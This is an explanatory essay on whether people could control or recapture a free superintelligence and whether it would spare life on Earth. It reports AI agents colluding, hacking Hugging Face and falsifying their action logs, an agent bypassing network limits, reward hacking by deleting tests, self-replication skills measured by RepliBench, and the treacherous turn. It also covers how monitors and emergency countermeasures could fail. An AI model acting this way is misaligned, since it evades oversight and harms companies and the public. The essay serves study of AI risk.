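# Free superintelligent machines: whether humans could control them, and whether they would leave biological life alone

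## What is the dispute about free superintelligent machines?

A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, though several companies say they aim to. Researchers who expect such machines disagree about whether people could control them, and those who expect control to fail disagree about what would happen next. Some think machines free of human control would head for space, where nearly all energy and matter lies, and would have little reason to harm life on Earth. The best-known advocate of this view is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose laboratory developed long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that phones later used for speech recognition and translation. Others, including the American researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answer that machines indifferent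 to life would destroy it as a side effect of other work, however many resources they had.

### The terms

A computer beat the best human chess player in 1997, and a cheap laptop can now do the same, but a chess program can only play chess. A superintelligence would have a lead that large over humans in medicine, engineering, persuasion and military planning all at once. Definitions vary slightly. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) describes a machine mind that solves virtually any kind of problem faster and better than humans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes the stronger idea of an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The word has lately become a political label as well. President Trump wants people to call AI in general "superintelligence", and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey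 Hinton objected that the term has meant "smarter than people" for at least 20 years (Common Dreams, 2026).

A *free system* is an AI that runs on computers, money and copies of itself that its developers can no longer take away. An example would be a model that rents servers in several countries, pays for them from its own earnings and keeps running after its developer deletes the original. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Several days passed before anyone discovered the intrusion, according to Schlak, but the agents were not free systems because OpenAI could still contain them once it knew.

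An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that go against what its developers intended. A small-scale example, which involves no ill will, is a system that is trained to repair faulty software but learns to delete the tests that reveal the faults.

People have *lost control* when they can no longer stop, correct or replace the AI systems that matter. This can happen through a *takeover*, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power without the consent of humans. For example, systems that have obediently run a country's drones and power grid for years might suddenly stop taking orders. Amadori and colleagues describe a gradual way to lose control, in which AI systems replace people in one economic, political and social function after another.

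*Disempowerment* means that humans survive but no longer decide their own future. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that if people build systems more powerful than themselves without being able to control them, they lose their say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have lost theirs to humans. *Extinction* means that humans die out, as the Neanderthals did.

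### Three questions that people run together

The dispute is about whether people would keep control, whether they would survive, and whether the rest of the biosphere would survive. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future and are still alive. Machines might keep a few thousand people in sealed habitats for study while covering the continents with factories, in which case humanity would outlive most of nature. An engineered disease that killed only humans would leave other species alive. People in full control of their machines could still use them to ruin the biosphere.

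Common ways of sorting the debate blur this distinction. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will keep it under control and overpower every rival. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over many jobs without ending civilisation as we know it. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control and then either go extinct or be permanently disempowered. Schmidhuber fits none of these well. "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear," he told a United Nations summit on AI, in a speech that TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) excerpted. He concedes the first of the three questions but is hopeful about the other two, a position that is hard to see when extinction and disempowerment are grouped together.

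### How the idea arose

The idea that machines might surpass the people who make them is about as old as the computer. A World Economic Forum (2014) article traces it at least to Alan Turing, the British codebreaker and founder of computer science. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing during the war, gave the idea its standard form in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task will also design better machines than people can, and those machines will design still better ones. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later argument is about whether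 that condition would hold.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was willing to drop the proviso. In *Mind Children* (1988) he treated intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. People would live off their labour for a time, and then the machines would leave to seek their fortunes in the wider universe while their elderly parents faded away. This is close to Schmidhuber's picture, except that Moravec did not promise that humans would survive.

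In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have years of its own time to come up with helpful advice that would also let it escape.

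The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the danger to come earlier, with humans killing billions of other humans in a war over whether to build godlike machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called the people who want to build them Cosmists and the people who would fight to prevent it Terrans.

The subject was front-page news by 2014 and has remained so. Stephen Hawking warned that a full artificial intelligence would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and could end the human race, according to the BBC, quoted in the World Economic Forum article. Constantin reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 to call for a global body to contain AI. In the same month, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported Musk's suggestion that humanity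 might count it a success to have spread superintelligence beyond the Earth, although he still worries about safety.

### Schmidhuber's argument

Schmidhuber has made his case in interviews and lectures over some fifteen years, usually one part at a time. Together, the parts form an argument with five premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can make sure that all AIs are friendly. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from about 2011, he wrote that all such attempts "seem doomed". Once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI into which a user can plug any goal, many users will plug in many goals, and some of these will conflict with human ones.

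2. The most capable AIs will set their own goals. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, compares them to babies, who learn mostly by inventing their own experiments. An AI without that freedom will not become as smart as one that has it, he says, which gives anyone who wants the smartest machine a reason to grant it.

3. These AIs will be curious about life until they understand it. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that they would be "super interested in us" and in the origins of life and civilisation. Later on they will care more about others of their own kind.

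4. Beings fight when they share goals. The worst enemy of a man is another man, he told The Hindu, because the two want the same things. Creatures with different lives mostly leave each other alone. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG he observed that frogs take an interest in other frogs and politicians in other politicians, and that people do not set out to kill ants merely because they are smarter than ants.

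5. Space holds far more of what machines need. "There's a billion times more sunlight in space than here," in his words to The Hindu. The 2024 lecture extends the point to matter: almost all the material for robots, factories and further AIs lies outside what he calls "our little tiny biosphere".

6. So the machines will emigrate. They will spread through the solar system and then the galaxy, and have very little to do with humans. In 2017 he expected the expansion to begin this century and to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, with AIs travelling by radio at the speed of light.

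By "sharing goals" Schmidhuber means wanting the same thing, and he grants that this can lead to cooperation, as when a couple raises a family, as easily as to war. His premise is about rivalry over something scarce, which is why sunlight matters so much to him. If the machines don't need what we need, or if there is plenty for everyone, the usual cause of war is missing.

The time limit on curiosity also has a technical background in a 1990 design of Schmidhuber's, which he describes in the 2024 lecture. It uses two neural networks. One produces outputs, and the other predicts their consequences. The predictor learns to reduce its errors, while the first network learns to produce outputs that keep those errors large. Once the predictor has mastered something, the first network gains nothing more from it and moves on to things the predictor cannot yet predict. A machine with only this motive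 would study living things intently until it could predict them, and then stop. Its interest might not protect them even while it lasted.

Schmidhuber expects a tolerable life for the people who stay behind. He thinks they will keep inventing "luxury jobs", which consist mainly of dealing with other people, and will not much mind that smarter beings exist elsewhere. But when asked in 2024 how to prevent malicious uses of AI, he replied that nobody can, because there is no "us" to prevent them, only eight billion people with different opinions, some of them at war. Even so, he is more afraid of hydrogen bombs than of AI. He also thinks commerce discourages harmful AI, because companies have to sell products that customers believe are good for them. But that incentive applies to AIs that people buy and use, and his argument is about AIs that are no longer tools.

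### The concession about accidents

An interviewer from The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals. He said no, arguing that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are lots of frogs. He also acknowledged that humans are responsible for "the accidental extermination of a lot of species", including some that nobody knew existed, but said there would at least be no silly conflict of the kind seen in Schwarzenegger films.

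This concedes more than his tone suggests. The premise about shared goals explains why wars break out, but people did not go to war with most of the species they have wiped out, and often did not want anything those species had. They cleared land or moved cargo, and the animals were in the way. So even if Schmidhuber is right that machines would have no quarrel with us, we might not be safe from them.

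A second difficulty comes from his email interview, where he argues that the laws of physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help AIs to multiply and become dominant, and that the survivors will define in hindsight which values are good. If so, curiosity about life and a willingness to leave the Earth alone would also have to survive that competition. An AI that used the Earth's resources as well as those of space would have slightly more than one that used only space. The advantage might be too small to matter, but nothing in his account of selection favours AIs that leave the Earth alone.

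### Has his view changed?

The core of Schmidhuber's argument has not changed. His November 2024 lecture repeats his 2017 speech almost point for point. When an audience member asked about losing control of AI, he said he did not have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. In a lecture in Croatia in May 2026, he said humanity was perhaps the beginning of the evolution of intelligence and not its final stage, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking about colonizing the galaxy* (2026).

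He now talks more about robots. In Croatia he said that today's AI has mastered the digital world but not the physical one, and two months later he told Schlak that the real leap will come when robots can operate the machines and tools that only humans operate now. Such robots can build more robots, and the result is a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves its own hardware. This explains how AIs would get to space, which he said little about in his older argument. It also means the first robot factories would presumably be on Earth.

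There may have been a second change in Schmidhuber's argument, about goodwill. Scarfe (2025), in *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, introduces a podcast interview with the claim that superintelligent AIs will be fascinated by their origins and "motivated to protect life rather than harm it". Protecting life goes well beyond being curious about it, but the phrase is the host's summary, and it fits badly with Schmidhuber's own account. Teslarati quotes him as saying he told Musk, over hours of conversation, that AIs smarter than people will at some point "just lose interest". In his own words, the argument is still that AIs will emigrate and lose interest, and protection is at most an addition to it.

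### The opposing claim

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue the opposite in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers who grow an AI by training it cannot choose what it ends up wanting, so a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would almost certainly have aims that don't involve living people. Nearly any aim is easier to reach with more energy and matter and with nobody around to interfere, and the machine would start on Earth. They conclude that it would use up what people need to live, without hating them, and that the resources in space would give it no reason to spare the planet.

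The dispute is about what superintelligent machines would do to us once we lost control of them. Schmidhuber thinks machines with no particular interest in us would leave us in peace, while Yudkowsky and Soares think such machines would kill us. Both sides expect machines that far surpass humans, and both think people won't keep control of them by proving them friendly. Neither side expects the machines to be cruel.

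Hinton's position falls between theirs. He says that humanity is "toast" unless developers build AIs that really care about people, as a mother cares for her child, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what indifference would lead to, but he treats the danger as a serious probability rather than a near certainty. He told the Guardian, in the interview Common Dreams drew on, that nobody would board a bus that had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

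### What would decide it

Part of the dispute is about physics. It concerns how much a machine civilisation would have to give up to keep the Earth habitable, and whether it would have to do so early, when it still had few resources. If the Earth catches about a billionth of the Sun's light, the machines might lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. But the Earth also needs its darkness and its present temperature, and it is the machines' nearest supply of metal and the only place with factories.

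Part of the dispute is about motives. One view is that a machine with plenty of resources elsewhere would have no reason to take those on Earth. The other is that it might take them anyway, as a rich person may still pick up a coin from the pavement, unless it had at least a slight wish for living things to continue. That wish would have to come from curiosity or training, and it would have to last through every later redesign of the machine.

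Schmidhuber expects many AIs with many goals. Craig Kaplan, who designs AI systems, thinks that networks of AIs can keep one another in check. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, he and Shapira debate whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a single "Caesar" that wanted to conquer the universe. If they could not, it would make little difference that most machines were content to leave the Earth alone.

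All of this assumes that the machines are already free and will stay free. If people could shut down or recapture an escaped superintelligence, they would not have to rely on its motives.

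## Could people regain control of a superintelligence that is already free?

To regain control of a free system, people would have to find and stop every running copy, or cut the copies off from something they need, before the system did irreparable harm. Nobody has had to try this against a system much smarter than people, so the evidence comes from mathematics, plans for emergencies that have not happened, and tests and accidents involving much weaker systems.

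### A theorem about perfect safety checks

The best-known mathematical result is about checking programs before they run. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) proves that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. This can be very hard. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can solve this problem correctly for all programs. Suppose there were one, called Halt. Somebody could then write a program that runs Halt on itself and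 does the opposite of what Halt predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. Halt would be wrong about that program, so a Halt that is always right cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would do Halt's job:

1. Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists, and call it Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, it finishes in a finite time. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if it would not.
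2. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes, in isolation from the outside world, so running it cannot hurt anybody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful step.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
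6. T and I could have been anything, so the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, and therefore no perfect harm-checker exists.

A superintelligence is containable, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, if people have a control strategy that stops it whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy must include a harm-checker. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, with the state of the world as its input. Under these assumptions, predicting its behaviour would be as hard as predicting the behaviour of programs in general.

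Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the difficulty beyond harm. It shows that if a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no general method can answer it for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that "is this program superintelligent?" is such a question, so people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

### What the theorem leaves open

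The theorem is about a checker that is right about every program, but someone who wants to run one particular program needs much less than that. The paper's own example, the busy beaver, has since shown how large the difference can be. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of its size that do stop. No general method can identify busy beavers, but people have now identified the one with five internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals remained that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, ruled out all the rivals and produced a computer-checked proof that the candidate was the best.

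A checker can also err on the side of caution, approving only the programs it can prove harmless and refusing all others. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a perfect checker that must approve every harmless program. Engineers already take this cautious approach in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software, such as a train scheduling system, meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would have to take the whole world as input. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and not part of the proof.

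The proof also does not depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to a phone app. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening an app will not lead to nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

The theorem matters less for a system that is already free than its title suggests, because it is about predicting harm before a program runs. To regain control, people would need a way to reach the system. An engineer who cuts the power to a data centre does not have to predict anything, and even a perfect checker would not help if nobody could make the program undergo the check.

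### Yampolskiy's claim that control cannot last

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the author of *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues more broadly that no method can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong use language models to break interviews down into premises, including some that the speakers left unsaid, and reconstruct the version of his argument that he gave on Lex Fridman's podcast.

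Yampolskiy compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. He expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to rewrite themselves, while they deal with a changing world and with people who want to misuse them. Keeping them safe would be like writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more, which nobody has managed with any complex software. Formal verification can come close to certainty but never reach it, especially for a program that changes itself, which can store parts of its code elsewhere. Unlike a bank that has been hacked, humanity could not recover from a failure that caused its extinction.

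The comparison to a perpetual motion machine is too strong, because such a machine would break a law of physics, whereas Yampolskiy's case against bug-free software rests mostly on the fact that nobody has yet produced any. His premises support the conclusion that nobody can promise permanent control, but not the stronger conclusion that control will fail.

If control has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance that it lasts a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that it lasts five centuries is below 1 per cent. Over a long enough time, a small constant risk is as bad as Yampolskiy fears. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that control ever fails is only about 2 per cent. That is still no guarantee, but most people would accept the odds. The disagreement is therefore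 about whether safety would improve faster than the machines do, and Yampolskiy thinks it would not.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it would. On the same podcast he said that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that this contest never ends. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, which would block its messages as a spam filter does. He also expects discoveries to spread so quickly that nobody gains a lasting lead. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's arguments and found that both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. The two men differ over how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

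LeCun's position is harder to defend once a superintelligence is already free. The countermeasures he cites from history followed failures that people survived and learned from. His defence also needs AI assistants that match the attacker and still work for their owners, so it assumes that people have kept control of some very capable machines. It might work well against one escaped system among many obedient ones, but it would do little if the obedient ones were much weaker or had the same faults.

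### Russell's question about power

Stuart Russell, who made the earlier comparison with chimpanzees, asks how people could keep power for ever over entities more powerful than themselves. Humans dominate chimpanzees, which are physically stronger, by planning further ahead, making better tools and working together in larger numbers. Machines that did this better than us would have the same advantage over us. A chimpanzee cannot regain control by being more careful, because it does not understand most of what people do to it.

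One reply is that people often control others who are more capable than they are. Shareholders dismiss managers who know the business far better, and patients sue surgeons. They can do this because managers and surgeons depend on other people for salaries and licences, and live under laws that other people enforce. The reply holds for a superintelligence as long as it depends on people in a similar way.

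Russell's own answer is to build machines that are unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, explains why such a machine might leave its off switch alone. Let U be the value to a person of an action the machine could take. If the machine acts without asking, it can expect E[U], the average over everything it thinks U might be. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it proposes the action and lets the person decide, the person will allow it when U is positive and switch the machine off when U is negative, so the machine can expect E[max(U, 0)]. That is never less than either alternative. Suppose the machine gives its plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 8.

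Russell's answer works only if the machine's goal is to give the person what they want, it is unsure what that is, and it expects the person to know. A machine that was certain of its plan would gain nothing by asking, and one that expected the person to make many mistakes might do better to disable the switch. The reasoning doesn't apply to an escaped machine that is misaligned, because the value it is trying to increase is not the person's. Russell's answer would therefore not help people recapture a superintelligence, though it is a way to avoid having to.

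Engineers usually use "control" in a weaker sense. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries that Russell helped to plan, defines it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in this sense without forecasting the weather. Feedback control does not require a proof that nothing will go wrong, so neither the theorem nor the impossibility of a guarantee rules it out. It does require someone who can intervene, which the developers of a free system no longer can. Other people might be able to, depending on what the system needs to keep running.

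### What a free system needs

Software always runs on machines in particular buildings, and somebody owns them and pays for their electricity. A free system would have to obtain everything in the table below, and for each item there are people who could refuse to provide it.

| What the system needs | Who can refuse it | What would weaken their hold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Owners of data centres, who can cut off a customer or shut a building | Copies in many countries, or among millions of ordinary customers |
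| Electricity | Grid operators, who can disconnect a site | Generators or solar panels on the site; hospitals on the same line |
| Money | Banks, which check identities and freeze accounts | Cryptocurrency, stolen accounts, people who act as a front |
| Copies, and contact between them | Network operators, who can block traffic, and security teams, who can delete files | Backups in storage, private cables and satellites |
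| Repairs and new hardware | Technicians, and the few factories that make the best chips | Capable robots, or people whom the system pays or deceives |

A free superintelligence would need its hardware repaired. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, mostly because of faulty hardware. Training is an extreme case, because one broken part can stop the whole job, whereas a system running as many separate copies would lose only one copy at a time. But without technicians it would keep losing copies, and without chip factories it could not replace the broken chips.

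Several of these means of control are weaker than they look, because they work only if the people who have them know what they are dealing with and are willing to act. To a hosting company, the system would look like any other customer who pays on time. A government might protect a system that was making it rich or winning its wars. Shutting down a building is easy if its computers run only the escaped system, but much harder if they also process a country's payments.

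People's hold through repairs is likely to last longest, because repairs depend on physical work that machines cannot yet do. A free system needs people for this work, even if they don't know whom they are working for, until it has the robots that build more robots in Schmidhuber's account. People then lose the hold in the last row of the table, and soon most of the others.

### Emergency measures

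*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American policy research institute RAND, examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take, alone and at short notice, against a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. They are an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and the release of other AI programs to fight the hostile one.

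A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, it could put 500 volts into a conductor one centimetre long. But Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings also protect the electronics inside them. Windowless metal walls cut the field to a tenth, and large data centres may have this kind of shielding.

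The pulse might therefore spare the computers but wreck the power grid, which people depend on too. It would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and they might retaliate. And if the AI had backups or shielded robots, people would have crippled their ability to fight it. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable.

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it, none of which would remove the copies that already exist.

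- The large networks that form the backbone of the internet could stop announcing routes to one another, which would make most of it unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of these networks at the same moment, and most of them are probably abroad.
- The directory that turns names of websites into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Because other computers keep copies of the directory, most look-ups would go on working for about a day. An AI could use the numerical addresses and do without names altogether.
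- Crews could physically disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables, which carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

Losing the internet would harm everyone, because payments, public safety, industry and armed forces all use it. It would also hinder the people trying to hunt down the AI, who would have to coordinate without it.

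*Other AI programs.* Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs, which would find and delete it. He considers both highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other measures. A hunter/killer program would have an advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the hostile AI might have to scavenge for machines. But a program able to defeat a superintelligence would need much of the same independence and skill. People might have to leave it unrestrained for it to win, and it could then become a second escaped system.

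Vermeer concludes that existing measures are unlikely to be reliable, and that prevention and planning matter more. But he considers a severe scenario, in which the AI is already everywhere and threatens humanity, and one country has to act alone without preparation. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He also says that prior agreement between governments could allow quick local and national action. His study therefore leaves open whether people could recapture an escaped system, but suggests that they would need to do so before it had spread worldwide.

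People would also need to know what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as senior American officials during a global cyberattack. RAND did not tell them until the second round, set a week later, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives. The players' discussions showed that identifying the attacker was one of their main needs, because the right response to an attack by a foreign government might be wrong for an attack by AI agents.

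A more hopeful approach is to protect the things a superintelligence might attack, rather than try to catch it. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper's optimistic assessment of practical safeguards for infrastructure. If these safeguards worked, they would protect people against any hostile AI, including one that obeyed a criminal or a dictator. But defenders would have to protect water, power, food, hospitals and much else against an opponent that needs only one gap, which may be of a kind people have not thought of.

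### Measuring the ability to copy itself

All of this would matter less if AI systems could not survive on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure some of the skills this would require. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Others test whether a model can obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install it on new machines and keep it running.

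According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. The institute considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence unnoticed.

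If an escape takes four steps and a model has a 60 per cent chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all four is roughly 13 per cent. The true chance would be lower, since models are weaker at the later steps and the tests are simplified versions of the real tasks. But with ten independent attempts at 13 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75 per cent. A model that runs in thousands of copies therefore does not need to be reliable, although each failed attempt might alert somebody.

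These figures measure ability, not inclination. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly, which would make the measurements too low. It found no model reasoning about doing so, but warned that its methods could miss it. The figures are also more than a year old, and AI has advanced a good deal since.

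### The Hugging Face incident

The hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented case so far of AI agents doing something serious that nobody asked them to do. It began with a test of hacking skill at OpenAI. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. A fault in the test made some of their tasks impossible to complete.

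METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. More than 50 of them found the message board within hours of the first message. About 1,200 eventually used it, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. One agent became the coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. On 11 July the agents began their attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them.

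The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and they made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a version of the findings on the forum LessWrong, mentions one agent that judged the plan malicious and decided not to take part in the attack.

People were much slower than the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. That was nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the first message, and the attack was already over. Many of the agents had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish, and there was little traffic on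 the board by the end of 13 July.

METR's account has limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the large amount of material. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and a reader on LessWrong criticised it for taking credit for an independent inquiry under such terms. METR has said that such investigations should also examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would be worth knowing, because breaking into a company to pass a test is very different from breaking into one to survive. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it might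 be the last.

OpenAI also halted some of its own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a restriction on its network access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic, a rival developer, announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

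These pauses show that developers can still stop their own systems, which run on computers they own or rent. They also show how much depends on the developers, who decided for themselves when to stop and what to exempt. A pause in training would not affect a copy that had already left the developer's computers.

### From today's agents to a superintelligence

The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers and had no income, and METR's account gives no sign that they were trying to become independent. They did show that present systems can organise themselves in large numbers without instructions and do real damage for a trivial goal, and that the people responsible can fail to notice for days.

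If people fail to control a weak system, they have reason to expect trouble with a stronger one, but they learn much less from succeeding, because the weak system may have made mistakes that a stronger one would avoid. OpenAI took nine days to identify the agents, which was soon enough because they were pursuing a better score and their runs were coming to an end. A superintelligence trying to stay free might need far less time to put copies of itself out of reach.

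It might also wait, since a machine that understood how much it depended on people would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed them. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this a treacherous turn. People who want to catch such a machine early have to trust their tests and logs, so the institute's search for models that hide their abilities and METR's evidence of falsified records are both relevant. If people instead hand over their factories and power stations to machines step by step, there may be no escape to detect.

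Still, a superintelligence would need chips, electricity and repairs, although it could find better ways to get them, perhaps including some that nobody has thought of. People would probably have a fair chance of recapturing a system that still rented its computers and relied on human technicians, if they noticed the escape within days and could find its copies. Once it had spread around the world and could maintain its own hardware, no proposed measure seems likely to work.

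This is a problem for Schmidhuber's argument that machines and people would have little to fight about. As long as people can switch off a free system, it has a reason to act against them that is unrelated to competition for sunlight or metal. It would have that reason at the beginning, while it was still on Earth and couldn't yet use the abundant resources of space.

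## What would it cost machines to keep the Earth habitable?

Schmidhuber's argument works best if machines would give up little by leaving the Earth alone. They would forgo the sunlight that falls on the planet and the rock and metal in it, and they would lose time by building their first industry carefully. People usually cite the sunlight, but the lost time matters far more for machines that want to spread beyond the solar system.

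### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. At the Earth's distance, d, which is about 150 million kilometres, this light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius of 6,370 kilometres. The fraction of the Sun's light that it catches is therefore

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. So Schmidhuber's remark that space has a billion times more sunlight is too modest by a factor of about two.

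The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight (a terawatt, TW, is a trillion watts), and people need very little of it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies run on 0.8 TW, or about five millionths of the total. Growing their food takes more, because crops store only around 1 per cent of the light they receive, but food for everybody would still need only about a two-thousandth of the Earth's sunlight.

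The Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so machines that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would give up a great deal by leaving it intact. They might not need that much, however, since Mercury alone might supply enough material to build collectors for nearly all of the Sun's light.

### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

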